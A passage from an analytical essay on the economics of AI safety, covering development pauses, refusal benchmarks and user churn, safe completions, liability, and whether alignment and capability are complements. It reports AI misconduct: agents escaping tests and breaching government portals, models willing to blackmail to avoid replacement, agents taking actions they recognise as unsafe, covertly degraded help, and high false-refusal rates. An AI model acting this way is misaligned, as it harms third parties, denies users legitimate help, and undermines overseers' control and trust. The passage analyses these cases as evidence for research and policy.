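This helps explain why companies prefer to slow down together. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but wants its other proposals for slowing down to apply to the whole industry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. However, 北京商报 reports that Anthropic paused non-essential training after its models escaped from tests.

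Governments also worry about leads. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and wanted to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An 11-day pause would make little difference to a lead of several months, but repeated pauses could, and OpenAI expects to need more.

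### What a pause can save

The net cost of a pause is its total cost minus the cost of what would have gone wrong without it. After the July incident, OpenAI had to investigate the break-in with the security company CrowdStrike, rebuild parts of its research systems and pause much of its work. Preventing another such incident would save all of those costs and spare the company whose systems the model attacked.

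Suppose a pause costs $100 million in lost profit, and another serious incident would cost the developer $5 billion in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. The pause pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such an incident by two percentage points. Both sums are invented, and nobody knows how much the September pause lowered the risk. But a pause can be a good investment even if it isn't certain to prevent a disaster. The required reduction is even smaller if we count the harm to people outside the company.

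The saving also depends on when a developer finds a flaw, because it may have to throw away all the training done up to that point, whether that is a week or three months. OpenAI would probably have had to close the gap in its network eventually, so only the extra cost of doing it immediately, with training stopped, should be attributed to the pause.

Better monitoring can make later pauses shorter and less frequent, because a company that can reliably stop one dangerous job has less need to stop all the others. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a single job. By November, it had a central system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

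## Refusals, trust and adoption

A safety measure that is cheap to train and run can still be expensive if it drives customers away. Refusing legitimate requests is the most obvious way to lose customers, so most of the evidence on safety and adoption is about refusals.

### How researchers count false refusals

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, is the classic test of whether models refuse safe questions. Its 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), resemble dangerous ones, and the tester counts how many the model refuses. OR-Bench followed in 2024, with a "Hard" subset of prompts that earlier models tended to refuse. FalseReject, from 2025, is another set of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

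*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran these and other tests on six recent models. Each model answered every prompt once, and two models from other companies judged the reply. A reply counts as a refusal in the table only if both judges agreed. HarmBench contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
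| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, model's own refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with its external filter's blocks added | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

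XSTest is now too easy for its scores to separate these models. The newer tests still separate them, but their prompts are unusually likely to trigger refusals, so a one-third refusal rate there doesn't mean Haiku 4.5 refuses a third of ordinary requests. Opus 5's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts. It is 15.7% on FalseReject and 0.4% on XSTest, and Anthropic reports 0.09% on its in-house set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

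A model that never refused anything would score perfectly on all three tests of false refusals, so those scores mean little without the last column. Haiku 4.5 refuses more harmful requests than any other model in the table, but it also refuses more harmless ones on the two harder tests.

The two rows for Opus 5 show that nearly three-quarters of its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard come from the filter, which stops the request before or while the model answers. Blaming all of them on safety training would overstate the training's effect almost fourfold. GPT-5.6 Sol also has a filter, which blocked about 2% of all the prompts in the study, but the table excludes those blocks.

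Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Some researchers only search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Across all the prompts in the study, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, phrase-matching undercounted refusals, finding 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

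According to Anthropic's September 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless test requests and handled 94.67% of the harmful ones safely when it had no standing instructions. In Anthropic's consumer app, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and handled 99.53% of the harmful ones safely. How good a trade this is depends on the mix of requests. If users send 100 harmless requests on the tested subjects for every harmful one, the instructions cause about seven false refusals for each harmful answer they prevent. The figures exclude the external filters.

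A model's average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for one profession. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the full set, which included riskier prompts, and DeepSeek R1 refused none. The benign figure comes from only 12 prompts, each asked five times, so it is much less certain than a figure from 60 different prompts would be. But a biologist who was refused nearly that often would stop using the model for biology.

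False refusals don't fall with every new release. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

OpenAI used to train its models to either comply with a request or refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this approach in o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. o3 fully answered a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request. Such training can cause a model to turn away honest customers over poor phrasing while still helping attackers who make their requests sound harmless.

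For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe completions, which judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, the model earns

reward = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer with dangerous details scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. Helpfulness includes offering alternatives, which means that even a refusal can earn a decent reward if it points the user somewhere useful.

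Yuan and colleagues tested this on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared how the two versions answered 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illegal activity, some of them innocent. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, although those two models differ in many other ways.

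Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how it was scored. In a separate test with an automatic grader, a flat refusal got the lowest of four helpfulness scores, so a model that offered malicious users alternatives was bound to score higher. Helpfulness did improve most on malicious prompts, by more than one point, and only slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts, which matter far more for keeping customers. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

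This is still some of the best evidence that developers can reduce the drawbacks of refusals without giving up protection. But both versions had safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether that training still reduces capability.

### How people rate a refusal

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Many votes were ties, so normal answers won only 36% of the time. Refusals for lack of ability or information won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4%.

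These numbers probably exaggerate how much refusals annoy people in everyday use. Voters on the site see a refusal next to another model's answer, while ChatGPT users see only the refusal. The models that refuse most may also be worse in other ways, which Pasch's simple win rates don't adjust for. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, such as a request for illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed their request.

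*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested different kinds of refusal on 480 people. Direct refusals drew the worst reactions. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a direct refusal, which supports OpenAI's change of method. Whether the person had a good or bad reason for asking made almost no difference.

User ratings are a poor guide to an answer's value. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were more satisfied with made-up answers than with a system that admitted it couldn't answer. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still low. These weren't safety refusals, but ratings of safety refusals have the same problem. Someone who acts on invented medical advice can end up much worse off than someone who got none, and a rating given right after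 the answer won't reflect that.

### Whether refused users leave

People can dislike a refusal and keep using the product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether they leave. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev searched public chat logs for such cases and compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers.

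The logs covered 15 models, most of them now old. Kireyev could make a precise estimate for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

Simply comparing users who were refused with users who were answered can badly overstate how much refusals drive people away. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. After adjusting for what they had asked, Kireyev found a difference of only three points, which could be due to chance. The unadjusted gap was larger because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does.

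The effect also depends on who is using the model. The penalty for a refusal by GPT-4o was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. Across three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024, the penalty fell from 17.4 to 9.8 points. Better refusals or a change in the users might explain the decline.

Users who send another message aren't necessarily satisfied. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused users were eight percentage points more likely to continue, though the margin of error was wide. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the refused request, so the extra activity was mostly people trying to get around the model. A user who got a complete answer may stop because the job is done.

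The total effect on a developer depends on how common refusals are. If a model refuses 1% of conversations and each refusal lowers the chance of another message by eight percentage points, the average chance falls by 0.08 points, which hardly matters. But Kireyev measured only effects within a conversation. Someone who gets a refusal every working day may cancel their subscription, and that could be a much larger loss.

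### Image generators, open models and blocked biologists

Market share would be better evidence than votes or messages, if anyone could isolate the effect of safety on it. The usual example is DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched in 2022 with limits that hindered some legitimate uses. The competing image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike uses the case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* to illustrate how a company can lose customers because of a performance tax, but warns that it is only a correlation.

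OpenAI could have lost many users because of its strict limits, or hardly any, since the products also differed in other important ways. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free, run it at home and build new tools on it, while DALL·E 2 was available only through OpenAI. Many people would have preferred the free, modifiable product even if both had identical content rules. Midjourney is a somewhat better comparison because it was also a closed service, but its pictures had a distinctive style, and its price and the way people used it were different too.

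In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same website as Pasch to model how people choose between language models. Commercial models refused more often than open ones but gave better answers and had larger market shares. Their refusals let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, commercial models could gain more market share.

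Refusals appear to send some users elsewhere, but model quality appears to matter more overall. This switching also reduces the social benefit of refusals. When a refused user gets the same answer from an open model, the first developer loses a customer without making anyone safer. A refusal protects people only if the alternatives are less capable or also refuse.

Claude Fable 5 would be a cleaner test than DALL·E 2. Anthropic launched it with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker Claude model. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a launch figure that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI scored the model both with the weaker model's answers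 included and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the score on Vals AI's broad index, but lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%.

Most customers were therefore almost unaffected, but biologists couldn't get the help they would have paid for. Passing questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them raised the GPQA Diamond score by 37 points, so it is an easy way to reduce the harm from a false refusal.

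Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew these filters would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built better ones. Anthropic therefore accepted some of the false refusals in exchange for an earlier release, and an analyst who counts both the refusals and the delay it avoided as costs of that decision overstates the total. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, while checking that it would still generally catch harmful requests. Professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

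Because the filter changed and Fable 5 didn't, Anthropic could compare how much biologists used the model before and after the update, with users in other fields as a control group. That would show how much business Anthropic had lost because of the old filter. The announcement contains no such figures.

Fable 5 also showed how a safety measure can damage trust far beyond the requests it affects. At launch, Anthropic limited the model's help with developing frontier language models because it was concerned about speeding up less careful competitors. Unlike the biology filter, this limit gave users no sign that it was active. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) drew attention to the policy, which affected about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and Anthropic withdrew the covert limits, as Goldman (2026)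 reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The reaction isn't surprising, because a programmer who gets a bad answer under such a policy can't tell whether it is a mistake or deliberate, even if the limit didn't affect that request.

### When Italy lost ChatGPT

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country for about four weeks. Because the ban was sudden, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in other European countries. However, the dispute was about privacy, and losing a whole service is far more drastic than getting a few refusals.

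*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It found that Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. That figure does not appear in the revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users. It found that without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity in a short period around the ban.

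Many Italians got round the ban, which makes its effect look smaller. If those who did so lost nothing,

measured effect = effect on those who lost access × share who lost access

If a quarter of the programmers used a workaround, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% for the rest. The 2023 paper did find a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing censorship.

The productivity results conflict too much to support an estimate of the harm from losing access. The workarounds are more informative because they show that people will go to some trouble to keep a tool they value. A user who gets a false refusal can usually switch to another chatbot with much less trouble.

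### What too little safety costs

The comparison so far has been with a model that refuses less and has no other problems. Without safety training, a developer would also have more lawsuits, more accidents and more angry governments, so a realistic baseline should include these problems.

OpenAI has had all three despite its safety measures. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press in October 2026, reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company that month, after Florida sued in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private lawsuits also allege harm. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different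 age groups, and the courts have not yet ruled on the states' claims.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An accident that does little damage can still hurt the developer if it leads to new restrictions.

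As with a pause, the losses that safety training prevents should be subtracted from its gross cost, but they are hard to estimate. OpenAI trained ChatGPT for safety, so these cases show only the cost of the failures that remained. Nobody has observed how many more there would have been without the training. More training might not have prevented all of the remaining failures, either. If OpenAI exaggerated how safe ChatGPT was, more accurate advertising would have addressed that part of the states' complaint without any change to the model. Tighter limits on the agent's access might have been as effective as better training in preventing the Medicare breach. If either would have been enough, an analyst can't credit the full saving to both.

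An estimate of social cost has to leave out damages because, like inspection fees, they only transfer money. If OpenAI pays $10 million to an injured family, the cost to society is the injury plus the lawyers' time.

### What buyers will pay for

Customers have good reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. A company wants an AI agent that follows instructions, keeps its data private and doesn't delete its files. The blog post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that a lot of safety work is ordinary engineering of this kind, and that companies might call it "product". That seems right for invented facts and ignored instructions, which annoy users even if nobody calls them safety problems.

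The most that a business should pay for a safer model, if it cares only about money, is

value of the protection = reduction in the chance of an accident × the part of the loss that the business bears

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to process claims, and a safer version lowers the yearly chance of a €2 million data leak from 1% to 0.4%. If the insurer bears the whole loss, the safer version is worth up to €12,000 a year. If €1.5 million of the loss falls on customers who can't recover it from the insurer, the safer version is worth only €3,000 a year to the insurer, though it still prevents €12,000 of expected harm.

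It is less clear whether businesses pay more for safety. Theory predicts that they will, but there is little direct evidence. A developer's claim that customers chose its model for safety is weak evidence, because they may have chosen it for its coding ability. A survey would help only a little, because respondents can say safety is important without having to pay for it. It would be much better to offer randomly chosen businesses the same model with different levels of protection at different prices, and see what they buy.

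Protection for third parties is harder to sell. A man who wants a fake intimate image of his neighbour sees the refusal as a defect and would pay to remove it. Most other customers would probably be glad that the model refuses him, but each has little reason to pay extra for this, because one subscription makes almost no difference to the neighbour's safety, and no difference at all if the man can get the image from an open model.

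Many measures protect both customers and other people. An agent that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page protects its owner's bank account and the strangers whom a hijacked agent might attack. The benefit to the owner alone may justify the measure. Protections for children are another mixed case, because the parent who pays for an account may want limits that the teenager using it would switch off.

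Lawsuits can give a developer a financial reason to protect people who aren't its customers, because it may have to pay for harm to them. This works best when the victim can show which model caused the harm and the developer can afford the damages. It would work badly for a biological attack, because investigators might never trace the attack to a chatbot and the losses could be many times what the developer is worth.

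## Whether alignment and capability are complements

A developer that must pay for the harm its models cause has more to lose from a powerful model than from a weak one, so safety may be worth more to it as its models improve. Economists would then call safety and capability complements, because more of one raises the value of more of the other. People use the word much more loosely in debates about AI.

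### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls alignment and capability complements may mean any of these:

1. One technique improves both. A developer trains a model on human feedback, for example, and it becomes more useful and less toxic.
2. Safety raises the value of further capability. A bank gains little from an agent that can run its accounts unless it can trust the agent with the money.
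3. Customers want both. The same buyer looks for a model that writes good code and doesn't leak data.
4. Research on one helps the other. Better models help safety researchers run experiments, and ideas from safety research end up in products.

Only the claim about value fits the economic definition, and it doesn't follow from the others. Suppose a customer would pay €5 a month for better answers and €3 a month for better privacy, whether or not they got the other. The customer wants both, but neither makes the other more valuable, so they aren't complements.

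OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately. One reason it gives is that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. That supports the idea that capable models help safety research, but it doesn't show that safety makes a model better at its tasks or worth more to customers.

### How a net cost can coexist with complementarity

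The table gives invented values for a weak and a strong model, each with and without safety.

| | Value without safety | Value with safety | Effect of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Strong model | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| Gain from upgrading to the strong model | 4 | 7 | |

A developer that has only the weak model loses 1 by making it safe, and is right to call safety a net cost. But upgrading to the strong model is worth 7 with safety and only 4 without it, so safety and capability are complements. The general condition is

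strong with safety − weak with safety > strong without safety − weak without safety

Safety can meet this condition even if it lowers the value of both models. If the strong model with safety were worth 13.5, safety would reduce the weak model's value by 1 and the strong model's by 0.5, and safety and capability would still be complements. Safety can also raise the value of both models without being a complement to capability. If it added 3 to the weak model and 1 to the strong one, upgrading would be worth only 2 with safety, compared with 4 without it. A negative alignment tax and complementarity therefore need separate evidence.

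The release of Claude Fable 5 is a case in which safety raised the value of capability. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could use the model's skills in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It added filters and sold the model to everyone. Without the filters, it would probably have restricted the model to vetted users, as it did with the less filtered version. But a less careful company could have sold the unfiltered model to everyone, at least until something went wrong. Part of the filters' value to Anthropic therefore came from its own unwillingness to release the model widely without them.

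Safety can also become more valuable because models are getting more dangerous. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as its best-aligned at the time, but *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's belief that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison of the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but can still put clients in greater danger because skilled guides lead harder climbs.

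Suppose an old model fails on two tasks in every 1,000, and each failure costs €100. A new model fails on only one, but it does more important work, so that failure costs €1,000. The harm per 1,000 tasks has risen from €200 to €1,000 even though the new model is twice as reliable. A safety measure that halves the failures would save €100 on the old model and €500 on the new one. Safety and capability are complements here because the measure is worth more on the more capable model. This gives the developer a better reason to invest in safety, but it is little reassurance to anyone else, since the new model with the measure would still cause €500 of harm, more than the old model caused without it.

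### The argument for a negative tax

Some people make the more ambitious claim that alignment can make AI systems more capable than they would otherwise be. Their argument has five premises:

1. Companies will keep building more capable AI, and competition will make them adopt whatever improves their products.
2. Some alignment techniques improve products. RLHF is the main example, since it made models both less toxic and more useful.
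3. Companies adopted RLHF because it was useful, and would have done so without any concern about catastrophes.
4. Researchers can find more techniques with the same double effect.
5. Such techniques will keep working as models become far more capable.

If all this is true, funding this kind of research could be a very good investment, because even a careless company would use the results. OpenAI has a similar hope. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable, and reports that it used its o1 model's reasoning ability to improve that model's own alignment. But OpenAI also says it doesn't yet fully understand how capability, safety and alignment are related.

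The premises about competition and the adoption of RLHF are fairly safe. It's less clear that RLHF is an example of safety improving capability.

### Does RLHF count as safety?

If alignment means getting a model to do what its developer wants, then RLHF is alignment, but the claim that alignment helps capability becomes nearly true by definition. A participant in the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if capability means anything that makes an AI more useful, alignment research is part of capability research. It would be a very small part, since faster chips and better programming tools make AI more useful without aligning it.

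The overall gain from RLHF includes the gain from helpfulness training, which every developer would do anyway, so it isn't proof of a negative tax. InstructGPT is especially poor evidence, because OpenAI didn't specifically train it to be harmless.

Critics of the argument that alignment and capability are complements reply that training for helpfulness alone would do at least as well. They are almost certainly right about refusals, from the point of view of the user who is refused. On mathematics and coding, careful safety training has lowered open models' scores by at most a point or two, so training for helpfulness alone could improve them only slightly.

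The critics' case is weaker on honesty and caution. If raters reward answers that look helpful, a model can learn to hand over flawed code without mentioning the flaw. Training it to admit the flaw is a safety measure that a programmer would pay for. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, refused fewer legitimate requests, and was less likely than any previous model to leave flawed code unreported. This shows that a developer can improve these behaviours together, though the upgrade changed many things at once, so safety training may not have caused the improvement.

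Alignment and capability don't always improve together. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. It seems mainly to have become more willing to help. If it had become better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, we would expect it to refuse more of the malicious ones.

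To test the critics' reply, a developer could take two copies of a helpful-only model, train one in honesty and caution without teaching it to refuse anything, and give the other the same amount of extra training in helpfulness. The developer could then compare how much of each copy's work customers accept. If they accepted more of the honest and cautious copy's work, this would be much better evidence for a negative tax than the history of RLHF.

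### Will it carry over to abler models?

Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, gives the best evidence in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment has kept up with capability so far. To measure alignment, Anthropic has one AI system put the model into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and try to make it misbehave, and another judge the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much more aligned between May and November 2025, while the company was greatly expanding reinforcement learning. In some tests, earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added a modest amount of training aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the behaviour fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

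Leike also writes that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. If he's right, a model's intelligence puts little limit on how it behaves, and the same kind of training could make its behaviour better or worse. This suggests that the alignment tax is small, because changing a model's behaviour seems to reduce its capability very little. It also suggests that capable models won't be aligned automatically.

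Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. But in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI argues that models have arguably passed the point where human supervision is reliable at scale, and that alignment has kept improving anyway, partly because models can monitor one another. If Barak is right, part of the transition beyond reliable human supervision, which worries Leike, has already gone well. Barak also thinks, however, that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes, and that models monitoring one another would stop being a safeguard if they began to scheme.

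Both wrote in early 2026, before the summer's security incidents. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

Nobody can rule out a sudden change, either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* criticises OpenAI for assuming that AI progress won't involve such changes. OpenAI's approach of learning from each model how to make the next one safe depends heavily on that assumption, although the company warns against assuming "alignment by default". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also judges most current models pretty well aligned but considers the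 problem unsolved. So the record since 2025 is evidence that alignment can keep up with capability for another generation or two, but much weaker evidence about models whose work people can't check.

### Research that helps both

Capability helps safety research. According to Leike, Claude writes almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment work. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

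Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares Claude with six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules on an alignment task. Claude's average score was 85%, while the researchers' methods closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score. The human figure comes from the same benchmarks that the methods were trained against, which is an easier test than a new kind of failure would be. Still, the difference is large enough that a safety team should not ignore it.

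But the same tools speed up capability research. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear AI that designs its own successors, because alignment research may not accelerate as much as everything else. OpenAI acknowledged in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. A method that doubled the pace of both would leave that ratio unchanged.

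*A note about differential technological development* goes further and argues that research can do harm even if it advances alignment more than capability, because some alignment work has to happen in sequence and extra researchers can't make up for lost years. Suppose the remaining steps need 20 years and dangerously capable AI is 21 years away. A project that shortens the alignment work by one year and brings the AI three years closer leaves 19 years of work and only 18 years to do it in. The conclusion depends on these invented numbers. If the AI were 30 years away, the same project would do no damage. It also depends on whether the capability would have arrived at that time anyway. A safety researcher who publishes an idea a month before a rival laboratory finds it has hardly shortened the time left.

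### Safetywashing

A correlation between safety scores and general capability is not necessarily evidence that alignment and capability are complements, because some safety benchmarks may largely measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found a strong correlation for many of the benchmarks.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score for each model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. This score, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings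 matched. A correlation of +1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship. Every safety benchmark is scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
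| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising advanced AI | +0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people have written | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

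Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. One of them, ETHICS, tracks capability about as well as an ordinary capability test does. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

A high correlation may mean only that someone has labeled a capability test as a safety test. Psychologists call this the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. GPQA is a difficult science exam, so models that are good at other exams naturally do well on it. The negative correlation for WMDP has a similar cause, since that benchmark tests knowledge of biology and counts a correct answer as unsafe.

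The choice of measure can create the problem, as it does with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always states 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. The first model scores better only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in language models, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

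"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. One of its examples is Google DeepMind, which it criticises for citing results from a version of the BBQ bias test in which the context makes the right answer clear. BBQ includes that version as an ordinary comprehension test, for comparison with the ambiguous questions, which do test for bias.

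Even if a good safety benchmark correlated strongly with capability, that wouldn't show that safety and capability are complements, because the study compared different models and didn't measure the value of either quality. They could still be complements if the correlation were negative. For example, if more capable models know more about weapons, training them to keep that knowledge from attackers becomes more valuable.

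### Replies to the study

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, objected that more capable models are usually newer, so their developers have also had more time to make them safe. The commenter added that if developers began removing dangerous knowledge from new models, the weapons benchmarks would start to show a positive correlation too. adamk agreed that the correlations don't reveal an intrinsic connection, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding the safety problems that more capability won't solve. adamk also hoped that researchers would find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability, which is very close to what supporters of a negative tax want.

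A later study supports the commenter's objection. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. They also put the models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information, and found that models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). Anthropic reduced this kind of misbehaviour to almost zero with targeted training, so the negative correlation may reflect what developers hadn't yet trained for rather than a general law about intelligent models.

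Wang and colleagues also show that correlations based on only a few models can easily mislead. Across seven models, safety on one benchmark seemed to trade off against safety on another (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The results also depended on the metric. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, knowledge correlated with a higher balanced score (+0.71 on one knowledge test) but only weakly with recognising harmless records (+0.16).

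Two surveys of AI agents together suggest that developers can't rely on greater capability to make agents safe, but that safety training can work well. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, which a test of ethical knowledge would miss. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that fine-tuning for safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

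### The Porter hypothesis for AI developers

The three versions of the Porter hypothesis translate fairly directly into claims about AI. The pressure can come from a law, public anger or a company's own commitments.

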